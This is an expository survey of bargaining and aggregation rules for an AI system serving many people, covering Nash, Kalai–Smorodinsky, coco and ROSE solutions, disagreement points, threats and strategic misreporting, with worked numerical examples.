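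Kaczmarek and colleagues illustrate the method with a flooded mine that has ten giraffes in one shaft and twenty canaries in the other. Blocking either shaft saves every animal in it and drowns those in the other. Blocking neither saves more than half of the animals in each shaft. One theory counts all the animals equally, and the other counts a canary as a quarter of a giraffe. With equal credences, an even draw between the two shafts has an expected score of 15 on the first theory and 7.5 on the second. Blocking neither scores 16 and 8, so both theories agree to it. If these scores are comparable, adding them up narrowly favours blocking the canaries' shaft, which averages 12.5 against 12 for blocking neither. The example of assisted dying follows the same pattern, although the two theories' scores differ much less here.

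Sometimes no deal is available, and the lottery decides. Suppose a person has 10 per cent credence in a theory that tells her to push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save two others, and 90 per cent in a theory that forbids it. The lottery gives her a one in ten chance of having to push him. One of Kaczmarek and colleagues finds this plausible and another strongly rejects it, so they offer a second version that replaces any remaining lottery with its most probable outcome.

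When a system serves two groups that can't find a compromise, the second version is majority rule. If group 1 had 60 per cent of the stakeholders on every issue and the groups could never compromise, group 2 would never get its way. With the lottery, group 2 would decide four times out of ten. Random choice seems an odd way to handle one person's moral doubts, but it can let different people share power. It would still be hard to defend when the minority's option violates someone's rights.

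### When people disagree about the facts

All the comparisons so far assume that the parties agree about what each option will lead to. Stakeholders often don't, and then adding up their utilities with fixed weights can leave everyone worse off by their own lights. Critch proved this in 2017 for a system that acts on behalf of two people over time. An efficient system must judge each person's prospects by that person's own beliefs, and it must give more weight to whoever predicts its observations better. After each observation, it chooses the action that maximises

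w_1 × P_1 × E_1 + w_2 × P_2 × E_2,

where w_1 and w_2 are the starting weights, P_1 is the probability that the first person gave to the observations so far, given the system's actions, and E_1 is the utility she now expects. P_2 and E_2 are the same for the second person.

In the cake example, the two people start with equal weights. The first thought the cake was 90 per cent likely to be red and the other thought 10 per cent, so a red cake shifts the weights to 9 to 1 in the first person's favour. The system gives her the whole cake if her share of the weight is above two thirds, so she gets a red cake and, by the same reasoning, the other person gets a green one. The system therefore carries out the bet from which each expected 27.

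A system with fixed weights can't do this. If the first person's share of the weight is below one third, the other person gets the whole cake whatever its colour. If that share is between one third and two thirds, they always split the cake and get 20 each. At exactly one third or two thirds, two divisions tie and the system could let the colour decide between them, but one person still expects no more than 20.

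When the parties share the same beliefs, P_1 and P_2 are always equal, so fixed weights are enough and Critch's formula reduces to Harsanyi's weighted sum. When their beliefs differ, efficiency requires the weights to shift, so they also shift under the Nash solution if the parties bargain over the system's whole policy in advance. Bargaining picks one efficient policy, which corresponds to a particular pair of starting weights, but it doesn't prevent either party's weight from falling afterwards.

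If one party gives each observation a probability of 60 per cent and the other gives it 50, the ratio of their weights shifts by a factor of about six after ten observations and about nine thousand after fifty. Both parties would have accepted this at the start, because each expected to be the better predictor.

Critch doesn't recommend running a system this way. In an interview with Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI research, he described the result as a trade-off between cooperation and fairness. Efficiency makes the joint system more attractive to each party than acting alone, which matters if the alternative is a fight over AI. But Critch feared that people might join such a system because their false beliefs made it look good, and then lose nearly all influence over it. He wanted mechanisms for the parties to share information first, so that they started on more equal terms.

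His theorem assumes that each party already knows what the other believes and that neither wants to change her mind, which is seldom true of real negotiators. If they share evidence and come to hold the same beliefs, they have nothing left to bet on and the weights stay fixed.

Critch points out that the weights shift in the same way as a person's confidence in a hypothesis that combines one party's beliefs about the world with the claim that her values are correct. Oddly, a party who predicts the system's observations badly would therefore lose influence over the system's policy on assisted dying, even if the observations had nothing to do with medicine or ethics. Designers could prevent this by fixing each party's weight on moral questions, but doing so would rule out some bets that both parties wanted to make.

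## Choosing the disagreement point

In the assisted dying example, the disagreement point for the two groups was the worst score on each view. In the moral marketplace, it is what each theory would recommend doing with its own share of the money. Nash's rule gives no answer until someone supplies a disagreement point, and a different one can lead to a very different answer.

### When Ben has an alternative

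So far, Ana and Ben's disagreement point has been (0, 0). Suppose Ben could rent a small machine elsewhere if the talks failed. The rental would be worth 2 units to him, and he would give it up under any agreement. The disagreement point is now (0, 2), but the possible agreements are the same.

The Nash solution now maximises u_A × (u_B − 2), which moves it from (6, 3) to (4, 4). In effect, the rule first gives Ben the four hours that match his fallback and then splits the other eight equally. Ana can now get at most 8, rather than 12, without leaving Ben worse off than his fallback, and Ben can gain at most 2 above that fallback. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives each of them two thirds of their maximum gain, which results in about (5.33, 3.33).

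The egalitarian solution moves from (4, 4) to (2, 4). Each of them gains 2 units there, and Ben can't use any more hours, so the rule leaves two hours a day unused. The utilitarian solution stays at (12, 0).

Ben doesn't use the rented machine under any of these agreements, but it still changes how much each owner gets. In Rubinstein's game, by contrast, an alternative worth 2 made no difference. Builders who apply Nash's solution have to decide whether the machine should affect the shares, and the answer may depend on how Ben got the money to rent it.

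### Threats

While the Nash solution lies on the sloping part of the frontier, Ana's utility is

u_A = 6 + (d_A − 2d_B)/2.

Lowering Ben's fallback by one unit therefore helps her as much as raising her own by two. Nash took the disagreement point as given in 1950, but in 1953 he let the parties choose it. Each party first announces a threat, an action it must carry out if they reach no agreement. The two threats determine the disagreement point, and the Nash solution is then calculated from there. Economists call these variable threats.

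Suppose Ana could delete Ben's files if the talks fail. Ben would lose 2 units, and Ana would lose 1 in legal fees. Once the talks had failed, she would have no reason to do it. But if she commits in advance to deleting the files if the talks fail, the disagreement point becomes (−1, −2) and the solution moves to (7.5, 2.25). She gains an hour and a half a day from a threat she never carries out. She also gains from the threat under the other two rules in the table.

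| Solution | System idle: (0, 0) | Ben can rent: (0, 2) | Ana threatens: (−1, −2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | (6, 3) | (4, 4) | (7.5, 2.25) |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | (7.2, 2.4) | (5.33, 3.33) | (7.84, 2.08) |
| Egalitarian | (4, 4) | (2, 4) | (4.67, 3.67) |

Ben can respond by threatening to delete Ana's files, which would reduce her payoff by 4 units and his own by half a unit. The disagreement point then becomes (−5, −2.5), and the Nash solution returns to (6, 3), where it was before either threat. But a breakdown would now hurt them both badly.

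Variable threats thus let power influence a rule that was meant to exclude it, and they give Ana a reason to find more ways of harming Ben. For states bargaining over a shared AI system, the equivalent of deleting files could be a weapons programme. Builders can refuse to count threats, but then they have to specify another fallback.

### Fallbacks for everyone

Ana and Ben could find out what happens if they don't agree by leaving their system switched off. Nobody can run that test for an AI system that serves all of humanity, so its builders would have to stipulate the disagreement point.

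A developer of a moral parliament, a program that divides a budget among moral views, reported in an online discussion that Nash bargaining was very sensitive to the choice of default. The team's first default was for each view to spend its own slice of the budget. Most views had an option that suited them well, so they all preferred this default to any adjustment, and no compromises emerged. When the team measured gains from a neutral zero instead, compromises appeared, but many views would have preferred to keep their own slice. In the developer's experience, anyone who is happy with the default gets disproportionate bargaining power.

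The status quo is an obvious default, but it favours people who like the world as it is. If Ana and Ben's system already works twelve hours a day for Ana, their status quo is (12, 0). No other outcome makes Ben better off without making Ana worse off, so every rule that requires both to accept must leave things as they are. Among billions of people, a few contented ones could block almost any reform. "Status quo" could also mean the future that the world is heading for without the AI system. Someone would then have to forecast which countries and companies would become most powerful in that future, and the bargain would favour them.

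A second candidate is each person's maximin payoff, the most she could guarantee herself if everyone else did their utmost to hurt her. Someone defended this choice to Kosoy by arguing that it leaves plenty of room for agreement and that nobody can end up with less than she could secure alone. Kosoy replied that hardly anyone can survive alone, so a person's maximin payoff is usually no better than not existing. It could be far worse, since it assumes everyone else is trying to hurt her. This disagreement point therefore protects most people from very little, while anyone with a private army could guarantee herself a good deal more and would bargain from a stronger position.

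A related default is the worst possible outcome on each view. In an example from the discussion of the moral parliament, one view counts suffering everywhere, and the other is concerned mainly with what happens nearby. Relative to the status quo, option A is worth 2 to the first view and 10 to the second, while option B is worth 4 and 6. The products are 20 and 24, so Nash's rule picks B. But the worst possible outcome is 10,000 units below the status quo on the first view and only 2 below it on the second. Measured from there, A scores 10,002 × 12, or about 120,000, and B scores 10,004 × 8, or about 80,000, so the rule picks A. B is now worth only 0.02 per cent more than A to the first view, so that view has less influence on the choice because its worst outcome is so much worse.

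In the 2021 discussion, Kosoy used everyone dying as the disagreement point, because she expected this to happen if nobody builds an aligned AI system. This choice guarantees each person an outcome they consider no worse than everyone dying, but it gives the most bargaining power to the people who mind that least. Suppose disagreement would kill Ana and Ben, and Ana counts this as a loss of 100 units while Ben counts it as a loss of 1. The Nash solution is then (4, 4), which gives Ben every hour he can use. Someone who would rather have everyone dead than accept any available future could block agreement altogether. Kosoy thought builders might need to filter out such outliers, and another participant thought it nearly certain that some people would be that extreme.

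A world with no people looks more neutral as a disagreement point, since nobody in it has any power. Unlike death, it also doesn't depend on a forecast about failed AI projects. But it fails in the same way, because if one person prefers the empty world to every other, no outcome improves on it for everybody and the rule selects it. The moral parliament's designer expected a similar difficulty with anti-natalists.

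Builders could drop the requirement that everyone do at least as well as they would under the default. That would end the vetoes, but people who expect to lose would have no selfish reason to take part.

### A random person's will

The remaining candidate is a lottery in which one person, drawn at random, decides everything if the parties fail to agree. This treats everyone equally and gives no one a veto, because each person prefers a reasonable compromise to a small chance of getting her own way and a large chance of someone else deciding.

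The idea comes from Bostrom's moral parliament, in which delegates negotiate as if a lottery would settle the vote, although it never does. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* discusses the parliament in connection with a proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky. Under this proposal, known as CEV, a very advanced AI would do what people would want if they knew what it knew, had considered all the arguments and understood themselves perfectly, wherever their wishes would then agree. In the parliament, a small group with strong feelings can outweigh a large group with weak ones. For example, animal-rights activists would not need to seize control of the AI to protect animals, because few other people would strongly want to harm animals.

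The lottery gives the same advantage to people who want to hurt others. In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023), Thomas Cederborg imagines a tiny number of fanatics who sincerely believe that heretics deserve to suffer and regard everyone else as a heretic. They would accept a lesser punishment for all heretics instead of a small chance of the maximum punishment. The other delegates have to bargain as if that small chance were real, so their best option is to agree to the lesser punishment. There is no limit to how severe this punishment can be, as long as the AI system can devise a far worse one.

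Some invented utilities show that Nash's solution has this result. Let the fanatics be 1 per cent of the population.

| | No punishment | Lesser punishment | Maximum punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone else (99%) | 0 | −1,000 | −10,000,000 |
| Fanatics (1%) | 0 | 10 | 100 |

If the other 99 per cent would impose no punishment, the lottery is worth −100,000 to them and 1 to the fanatics. Relative to the lottery, the lesser punishment is a gain of 99,000 for the majority and 9 for the fanatics. Sparing everyone would raise the majority's gain by only about 1 per cent and would leave the fanatics worse off than the lottery. The Nash solution, weighted by group size, is therefore to impose the lesser punishment with certainty. If the maximum punishment were a tenth as bad, the solution would be a 20 per cent chance of the lesser punishment, so the fanatics get more when the outcome they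 want is worse for everyone else.

In a note added to Arbital in 2023, Yudkowsky accepts the objection and calls it more than enough reason not to negotiate from a random dictator. In his simpler version, 1 per cent of people are trolls, and a troll can do 100 times as much harm with a given amount of resources as anyone else could do good. The random-dictator lottery is then worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 to an ordinary person. She would be better off with nothing, so the trolls can demand all the resources in exchange for doing no harm.

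That is the most they could demand, and a bargaining rule may give them much less. If the trolls value harmless projects as much as they value hurting people, Nash's solution weighted by group size gives them 2 per cent of the resources. Cederborg's fanatics are more dangerous because they want the suffering itself and will accept no harmless substitute. His objection also applies to the lottery that Kaczmarek and colleagues use for indivisible choices, if one party wants to hurt another.

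The lottery is meant to stop any solid majority from doing whatever it likes to everyone else, so Cederborg keeps it and changes which preferences count. The system would count a preference about Steve only if it expresses concern for his well-being or if he would approve of counting it. The same rule would protect everyone else, so the fanatics could no longer threaten the maximum punishment. Cederborg argues that any AI system that does what a group wants exposes individuals to this danger, because billions of other people decide which preferences about each person the system adopts.

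It is hard to say which preferences are about Steve. If Steve likes to hit people, his neighbours will want someone to stop him. That wish is partly about Steve, but he would not approve of it and it has little to do with his well-being. The builders would have to class it as a preference about the neighbours' own safety, but a fanatic might make a similar claim, that the presence of heretics endangers her soul.

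### Kosoy's recursive fallback

Kosoy later proposed calculating each person's fallback from what would happen if somebody were missing. For a group of one, the best outcome is whatever that person likes most. For a larger group, the procedure has three steps:

1. For each member j, find the best outcome for the group without j, in a world where j doesn't exist.
2. Set each member's fallback to the lowest utility that any of these outcomes would give her. This is usually the outcome in which she herself is missing.
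3. Apply Nash's solution to the whole group from those fallbacks.

The first step uses the results for groups with one member fewer, which in turn depend on still smaller groups, down to single people.

Suppose a selfish person gets utility 1 if she exists and 0 if she doesn't, while a misanthrope's utility is minus the number of people who exist, himself included. If she decided alone, she would be the only person to exist, which gives her 1 and him −1. If he decided alone, no one would exist, and both would get 0. Each person's fallback is what they get when the other decides, so hers is 0 and his is −1. If she exists with probability p and he doesn't exist, her expected gain over her fallback is p and his is 1 − p. The product of these gains, p(1 − p), is largest at p = 1/2.

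With an empty world as the fallback, the misanthrope would have got everything he wanted. With n selfish people, he does even worse. Their fallbacks are still 0, but his is −n, since they would all exist without him. Nash's solution maximises

p^n × (n − np),

which is largest at p = n/(n + 1). Nine selfish people would each exist with a probability of 90 per cent, and with millions of them the misanthrope hardly matters. They do better still if they care about each other. Two selfish people would each have a two in three chance of existing, but if both wanted as many of the pair as possible to exist, the average chance would be three in four.

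For Ana and Ben, the method again gives (6, 3). Without Ben, Ana would take all twelve hours, and without Ana, Ben would take his eight and have no reason to leave her anything. Each one's fallback is therefore 0.

As far as Kosoy could tell, threats make no difference to the result, because no step depends on what people could do to one another if talks failed. But for each person, the method needs a hypothetical world without them, which is hard to define if they have a family. If Ana's mother had never existed, neither would Ana. Another participant objected to any calculation that treats making people disappear as acceptable. Kosoy answered that these worlds are only hypothetical, and that people would actually disappear only if enough others had a strong enough preference for it. That is limited reassurance to someone many people hate. Even in the misanthrope example, each of the nine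 victims still has a one in ten chance of not existing.

Kosoy also described a version without missing people. Everyone exists throughout, and j's fallback is the outcome the AI system would produce if it served everyone except j. This version does not reward people for preparing to harm others. However, if the others hate j, their best outcome may be worse for j than death, and j would have to bargain from there. Kosoy agreed that it might be better to discount what she called "nosy" preferences, such as Alice's wishes about how Bob should live when Bob wants something else.

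### Bargaining twice

In the 2021 discussion, Kosoy had already suggested a way to do this. People bargain once with their nosy preferences removed, then again with their real preferences, using the first result as the fallback for the second round.

She divides everything a person might care about into her own experiences x_i, other people's experiences, and facts y that nobody observes directly. An operation that she calls denosing replaces person i's utility function u with

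D_i u(x_i, x_others, y) = max u(x_i, x′, y),

where the maximum is over every possible set x′ of other people's experiences. Person i is thus treated as if others were already living exactly as she would like, so she gains nothing in the first round from controlling their lives.

Suppose ten people hate Dora. Each of them values a good life at 10 and would get 5 more if Dora suffered. Dora values a good life at 10 and a life of suffering at 1. Everyone counts death as 0. If they bargain only once, with everyone's death as the fallback, the Nash solution gives Dora an 83 per cent chance of suffering. If 27 or more people hate her, it makes her suffering certain. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives her a 27 per cent chance of suffering however many people hate her. This fits Kosoy's view that the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution treats the infamous better.

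In the first of Kosoy's two rounds, the ten bargain as if Dora will suffer whatever happens. Each of them scores 15 whether or not the agreement makes her suffer, so this round gives everyone a good life. By their real preferences, that outcome is worth 10 to each of the ten and 10 to Dora. It becomes the disagreement point for the second round, so making Dora suffer would leave her worse off than if that round ended without agreement.

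The second round still allows exchanges that help both sides. If Alice's private world contains something that disgusts Bob, Bob's contains something that disgusts Alice, and neither cares much about keeping their own, they can agree to remove both. For people with extreme views about the world as a whole, Kosoy considered a stronger form of denosing that also removes their preferences about y. A critic worried that it might exclude the views of altruists who accept a risk of everyone dying because they fear great suffering. Kosoy was content to apply it to those who would really act on that view.

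The same critic raised a harder problem. Suppose one of Dora's enemies wants to experience her suffering in every detail, in a simulation so exact that it contains a copy of her. The copy's suffering is then part of the enemy's own experiences, which denosing leaves alone. The enemy may get this wish in the first round, and Dora can't undo it in the second. If the builders instead count the copy as another person, the enemy bargains as if the copy were suffering. But the copy actually gets whatever it wants, and the enemy has to experience that instead.

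Kosoy hoped that her broader theory of how an AI system should reason about the physical world would solve this. Denosing would then ignore anything that depends on running another user's mind, and almost any experience would count as satisfying the enemy's wish. But she admitted that the theory had serious problems. The critic asked whether a person could get around the restriction by wanting to experience the suffering of someone whom strong evidence shows to be Dora, without mentioning her mind. Kosoy and the critic did not settle the question.

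### The coco value

In 2013, Adam Kalai and Ehud Kalai instead accepted that threats matter and looked for a consistent way to account for them. Their coco value, short for cooperative–competitive value, applies to two parties who can make binding agreements and pay each other. It splits their situation into a team part, in which they cooperate, and a competitive part, in which they are opponents. If an outcome gives Ana a payoff of a and Ben a payoff of b, the team part gives each of them (a + b)/2, and the competitive part gives Ana (a − b)/2 and Ben (b − a)/2. Ana's coco value is the best result available in the team part plus the amount she can guarantee herself in the competitive part. Ben's is the same team result minus that amount.

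Suppose Ana and Ben sell ice cream. The beach brings in 100 euros a day and the airport 40, and only Ana has a permit for the airport. If both go to the beach, they make 50 each. The best total is 140, with Ana at the airport, so the team part is worth 70 to each. In the competitive part, Ana can guarantee 0 by going to the beach. Each one's coco value is therefore 70. To reach it, Ana goes to the airport and Ben pays her 30 of his 100 euros.

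Now suppose Ana can do 1,010 euros of damage to Ben's van at a cost of 10 euros to herself. If she did this at the beach, she would have 40 euros and Ben would have −960. Half the difference is 500, so the coco values become 570 and −430. Ben must pay her 530 euros a day instead of 30, even though she does not damage the van.

Nash's variable threats lead to the same values when the parties can pay each other. The result also follows from a short list of axioms, so someone who rejects the payment of 530 euros has to reject at least one of them. Another limit of the method is its assumption that an extra euro is worth the same to a person however many she has, which is reasonable when people bargain over ice cream but not when they bargain over the future of humanity. The method is also hard to extend to more than two players. Rachmilevitch showed in 2019 that the axioms then become inconsistent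 when combined with a mild condition about players who contribute nothing.

### Bargaining without rewarding threats

In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, the pseudonymous writer Diffractor argues that the coco value gives everyone a reason to invent worse and worse ways of hurting their opponents, purely to influence negotiations. Diffractor rejects the axiom that having more options never makes a party worse off. In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. A driver whose car came without a steering wheel does well, because any sensible opponent swerves. If she is given a steering wheel, the opponent can demand that she sometimes swerve.

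According to Diffractor, Ana's threat to damage the van works only because she knows that Ben will settle. If the talks failed, she would regret having made it. Diffractor therefore suggests a fallback in which each party does what is best for itself, given what the other does. In the ice cream example, both go to the beach and make 50 euros each. The agreement adds 40 euros to the total, and an equal split gives them 70 each, whether or not Ana can damage the van.

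Diffractor would let the parties coordinate their fallback through a shared random signal, as drivers do at traffic lights. Game theorists call the result a correlated equilibrium if nobody gains by ignoring the signal. Computers can find correlated equilibria far more easily than Nash equilibria, but a game may have many. For example, if Ana can commit to damaging the van only if Ben comes to the beach, there is also an equilibrium in which he stays at home and she makes 100. From that fallback, an equal split of the gain gives her 120 and Ben 20. With more than two parties, the builders must also decide whether those outside a coalition would cooperate or fight among themselves. Diffractor found this unsatisfying and presented the whole question as open.

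One commenter doubted that extreme threats lack credibility, because an agent that can choose its whole policy in advance can choose to carry out its threats, and may do better as a result. The commenter also noted that an equilibrium fallback rewards people for changing what they want. If Ana came to enjoy damaging Ben's van enough to outweigh the 10 euros it costs her, she would do it even after talks had failed, so the threat would count. The commenter proposed instead that the disagreement point should be whatever actually happens when bargaining breaks down. This would have to be based on cases in which talks did fail, since people never see the conflicts they avoid. Another reader remarked that people should ideally decide which axioms to give up before they have a motive to look for one to reject.

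Diffractor's later proposal is the ROSE (random-order surplus extraction) value. It is based on a hypothetical in which one party, chosen at random, moves first. The other then does whatever is best for itself, unless the first compensates it for doing something better for the pair. The first mover claims as much as it can this way, and the second keeps any further gain the two can make together. The ROSE value is the average of the results over both orders.

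If Ben moves first, he goes to the beach. Ana would make 50 euros by joining him, so he pays her just over 10 to go to the airport instead and ends up with about 90. If Ana moves first, the most she can claim is 50, and Ben keeps the other 90. The ROSE values are therefore 50 for Ana and 90 for Ben. They stay the same when Ana can damage the van, because the damage reduces what Ben can pay her by as much as it reduces what he would get by refusing.

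Ana's threat to damage the van only if Ben comes to the beach still works. If she moves first, Ben would rather stay at home, so she can claim 100. This raises her value, which is the average over the two move orders, from 50 to 75. Diffractor recognised this weakness, but its effect is limited. Ana would still get 75 if she could do a million euros' worth of damage, whereas under the coco value her share would grow with the damage she could do.

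Resisting threats in this way can look unfair. Ana gains nothing from going to the airport, although half the plan depends on her. A reader of Diffractor's proposal illustrated the same problem with the example of a baker who has already made a loaf and can only sell it to Alice or throw it away. Under the ROSE value, Alice pays one cent, which is too little for the baker to make a living. The reader added that the baker would do better to agree on a price before baking, when refusing would still save him the cost of the ingredients.

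In bargaining problems like that of Ana and Ben's AI system, the method selects what Diffractor calls a ROSE point. On a straight frontier, this is halfway between the best outcomes each could get without pushing the other below the fallback. For Ana and Ben, those extremes are (12, 0) and (4, 4), so the ROSE point is (8, 2). Ana can't move it by threatening to delete Ben's files, because a worse fallback doesn't change the extremes. If Ben can rent a machine worth 2 units, the ROSE point moves to (6, 3), since Ana can then ask for no more than 8. Like the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, though, the method has the drawback that Ben gets less because he runs out of work after eight hours. Without that cap, the ROSE point would be (6, 3).

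A ROSE point is never worse for either party than tossing a coin and letting the winner choose, as long as the loser can still walk away. The loser's option to walk away distinguishes this coin toss from the lottery that Cederborg criticises, in which the winner can do anything to anyone.

Some bargaining problems have several ROSE points, and each party may prefer a different one. Diffractor suggests that they bargain again over which to use, and repeat this until the remaining differences are tiny. A reader asked what would stop players from making threats again at that stage, since one stubborn player could risk the entire agreement to avoid losing a small part of it.

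## Finding out what people want and computing the solution

Once the builders have chosen a disagreement point, they still need to know the feasible set and everyone's utilities. If someone can write down a convex feasible set, standard software can quickly find the largest product of gains. Getting accurate inputs is much harder, because people may not know their own utilities, and those who do may gain by lying about them.

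### Why false reports pay

Suppose Ana and Ben have to divide 100 euros. Ana's utility for x euros is x, and Ben's utility for y euros is √y. Ben is risk-averse, and values a 50% chance of winning 100 euros the same as a certain 25 euros.

The Nash solution maximises x × √y, where x and y are Ana's and Ben's shares of the 100 euros. An extra euro raises Ana's gain by a fraction 1/x and Ben's by a fraction 1/(2y). These are equal when Ana has twice as much as Ben, so she gets 66.7 euros and he gets 33.3. If Ben claims that his utility is simply y, he gets 50 euros instead, and his true utility rises from 5.8 to 7.1. Ben gains a little less from the same lie under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives him 38.2 euros if he is honest and 50 if he is not.

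Nash's rule gives Ben less money because he dislikes risk, exactly as Rubinstein's game would if he were twice as impatient as Ana. In both cases, Ana's gain has twice the weight of his. An arbitrator might well think that Ben's caution is no reason to give him less, in which case his lie corrects a fault in the rule.

Crawford and Varian (1979), in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, studied this kind of lie when there is a single good to divide. If people may report any utility function that doesn't imply a taste for gambling, each does best under Nash's rule by claiming to be indifferent to risk, whatever the other person reports. When a person has y euros, one more euro can raise such a function by at most a fraction 1/y of its current value, and a straight line achieves that maximum. When both people do this, they split all the money equally, but the rule no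 longer responds to anyone's real attitude to risk.

With several goods, people also differ in what they want, and no single lie is always best. Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, analysed a game in which two people report utility functions and a bargaining solution then divides the goods. The solution can be any of a class that includes Nash's and Kalai and Smorodinsky's. Suppose instead that both people had equal incomes and bought the goods they wanted at prices that left nothing unsold. Sobel proved that any division this market could produce, given people's true preferences, is also an equilibrium outcome of the reporting game, meaning that some pair of reports leads to that division and neither person can gain by changing their own report.

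This makes some lying look harmless, since a market with equal incomes is a respectable standard of fairness. It also means that Nash's rule and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule can lead to the same division once people report strategically, so the choice between them might make no practical difference. But the theorem covers only two people who divide goods and lie about their utility functions. People can also lie about their fallbacks. If Ben falsely claims that he could rent a machine worth 2 units, the Nash solution for the shared AI system changes from (6, 3) to (4, 4), and he gains two hours a day.

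### An AI lawyer for every user

In the 2021 discussion, Kosoy wrote that even if an AI system could learn a single user's values perfectly, a group of users would have reasons to misrepresent theirs. She suggested giving each user a virtual "AI lawyer" that submits the best possible report on that user's behalf. Users would have no reason to lie to their own lawyers, and because all the lawyers would be equally good, people who are clever at manipulating the system would have no advantage. Kosoy accepted that the result would still differ from the bargaining solution for people's true utilities.

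Wei Dai, whose essay had started the discussion, replied that the lawyers would have the same incentive to lie as their clients. A lawyer could falsely claim that the client considers some outcomes worse than death, which was Kosoy's disagreement point. The rule would then have to exclude those outcomes and choose one the client likes more.

The same tactic works in Ana and Ben's case. If Ana's lawyer claims that she would prefer no agreement to anything less than 8, the Nash solution moves from (6, 3) to (10, 1). If Ben's lawyer also claims that he needs at least 3, meeting both claims would take fourteen hours a day. No division satisfies both, so the system stands idle even though both owners could have gained from it.

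Each lawyer would therefore exaggerate until the benefit of a slightly bigger lie equalled the added risk of no agreement. Wei Dai concluded that the probability of everyone dying could not be zero. This conclusion depends on the lawyers being unsure what the others will say. If they knew, each could stop just short of a clash, as the players can in Nash's demand game, but they seem unlikely to know this with billions of clients. Each lawyer would also consider only the harm to its own client, although a failed agreement would kill everyone. Wei Dai compared this to an AI race and to the overuse of a common pasture. If failure really led to something milder than death, and the lawyers knew it, they would lie more and agreements would fail more often.

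Kosoy agreed that lawyers were not a very satisfactory solution and listed alternatives. Less powerful AI might be used to build reliable lie detectors, although these might miss people who deceive themselves. Such AI might also make it possible to upload users' minds, which the more powerful system could then inspect directly. The system could learn from records of what people did before it gave them a reason to lie, if those records contain enough information. Its designers could also build in assumptions about human values that rule out the most blatant lies. Someone might also invent a procedure that gives people an incentive to be honest, but most known procedures of this kind rely on money, which doesn't seem to apply here.

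The built-in assumptions would help most against the lie Wei Dai described, since very few people would really rather die than live an ordinary life. They would help less against plausible exaggerations, such as Ana's claim that she needs eight hours. Past records are limited because they show what people chose from the options they had, and few of those choices reveal what they would want from a future with far more options.

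### Bargaining from directions

A system could also ask people for less information. Gupta, Karabag and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities*, designed a mediator that never sees anyone's utilities. It starts with a proposal x and finds out each person's favourite outcome and the direction in which each would most like to move the proposal. It then changes the proposal to

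x + α(r_1 g_1 + ... + r_n g_n),

where g_i is an arrow of length one in person i's preferred direction, r_i is the distance from the proposal to her favourite outcome, and α is the size of the step. The mediator repeats this with smaller and smaller steps. People whose favourite outcome is far away pull harder on the proposal.

The mediator needs the distances because directions alone can lead to arbitrary results. If two people want to move in opposite directions along a line, arrows of equal length cancel out, and the mediator would stop wherever it started. Weighting each arrow by the distance to that person's favourite point takes the mediator to the midpoint between the two favourites.

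Gupta and colleagues prove that no method using only the directions in which people want to move can always find the Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Suppose two people have to choose a number x between 0 and 1. One wants 0 and has a loss of x², the other wants 1 and has a loss of (1 − x)², and disagreement gives each of them a loss of 1. Both solutions pick one half. If the first person's loss were x⁴ instead, the Nash solution would be about 0.60 and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution about 0.62. But the first person would still want to move towards 0 and the second towards 1, so a method using only these directions would have the same information in both cases and could not find the right solution in both.

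The mediator therefore applies a different bargaining rule. Gupta and colleagues prove that wherever the mediator settles, no small change would help everyone at once. The rule treats people symmetrically, and if there is only one point where the mediator can settle, it also satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives. If each person's hidden cost function is smooth and curves upwards everywhere by at least some minimum amount, the mediator will settle from any starting point.

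The mediator's result also stays the same when someone's utilities are stretched unevenly, as long as the order of outcomes doesn't change. Gupta and colleagues see this as protection against exaggeration and against faulty models of people's preferences. But it also means the mediator ignores differences in attitudes to risk, such as the difference between utilities of −x² and −x⁴, which von Neumann–Morgenstern utility was designed to measure.

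It also replaces arbitrary units of utility with arbitrary units of distance. If two people are meeting along a road that is slow at one end, the midpoint in kilometres is not the midpoint in minutes. The result can also depend on how the mediator breaks ties. In Ana and Ben's case, Ana's favourite outcome is twelve hours for herself, but Ben is equally happy with eight hours or all twelve. The result is (8, 2) if the mediator treats eight hours as Ben's favourite, and (6, 3) if it chooses twelve.

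The formula contains no disagreement point, so someone could end up worse off than without an agreement. People can also still gain by lying. If one person's real favourite is 0.3 and the other's is 1, the mediator picks 0.65. If the first person behaves as if her favourite were 0, the mediator picks 0.5, which is closer to what she wants. The theorems of Gupta and colleagues cover people who exaggerate how much they care, but not people who misstate what they want.

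Gupta and colleagues tested the mediator in two simulations. In the first, ten agents in two groups of five chose positions on a plane. Each wanted to be near the centre, close to its own group and away from the other. The mediator, the Nash solution and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution all produced balanced arrangements. When the researchers squared one group's costs while keeping their signs, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions shifted in that group's favour, but the mediator's result stayed balanced.

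In the second simulation, ten investors with different time horizons and attitudes to risk shared a portfolio of 5 to 50 stocks. At every step, the mediator estimated each investor's preferred direction by asking them between 1 and 10,000 times which of two portfolios they preferred. More questions gave more accurate results, and portfolios with more stocks needed more questions. Even with few questions, the typical result was closer than the starting portfolio to what exact directions would have produced, though this is a weak test. No human investor would answer thousands of questions at every step, so in practice a model of each investor would have to answer them.

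### Steering a generative model towards Nash's solution

*Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* keeps Nash's rule and uses a neural network to find its result. The network receives three numbers for each of two parties: fallback, budget and priority weight. A diffusion model, the kind used in many image generators, then starts from a random pair of utilities and removes the randomness in 10 to 15 steps. It is trained to move towards pairs like those in past negotiations.

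In roughly the last quarter to two fifths of this process, the system also pushes each estimate in the direction that lowers a guidance score. In simplified form, the score is

−α × (sum of the logarithms of the gains) + β × (shortfalls below the fallbacks) + γ × (excess beyond the frontier).

The first term rewards a larger Nash product. The other two penalize outcomes that leave someone worse off than they would be without an agreement, or that the parties could not achieve. The weights α, β and γ set how much each term counts.

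The paper proves that a large enough β brings the estimate into the region where neither party is worse off than under its fallback. It also proves that the process approaches Nash's solution if the model has learned the data perfectly and the frontier curves outwards. A trained network can learn the data only approximately.

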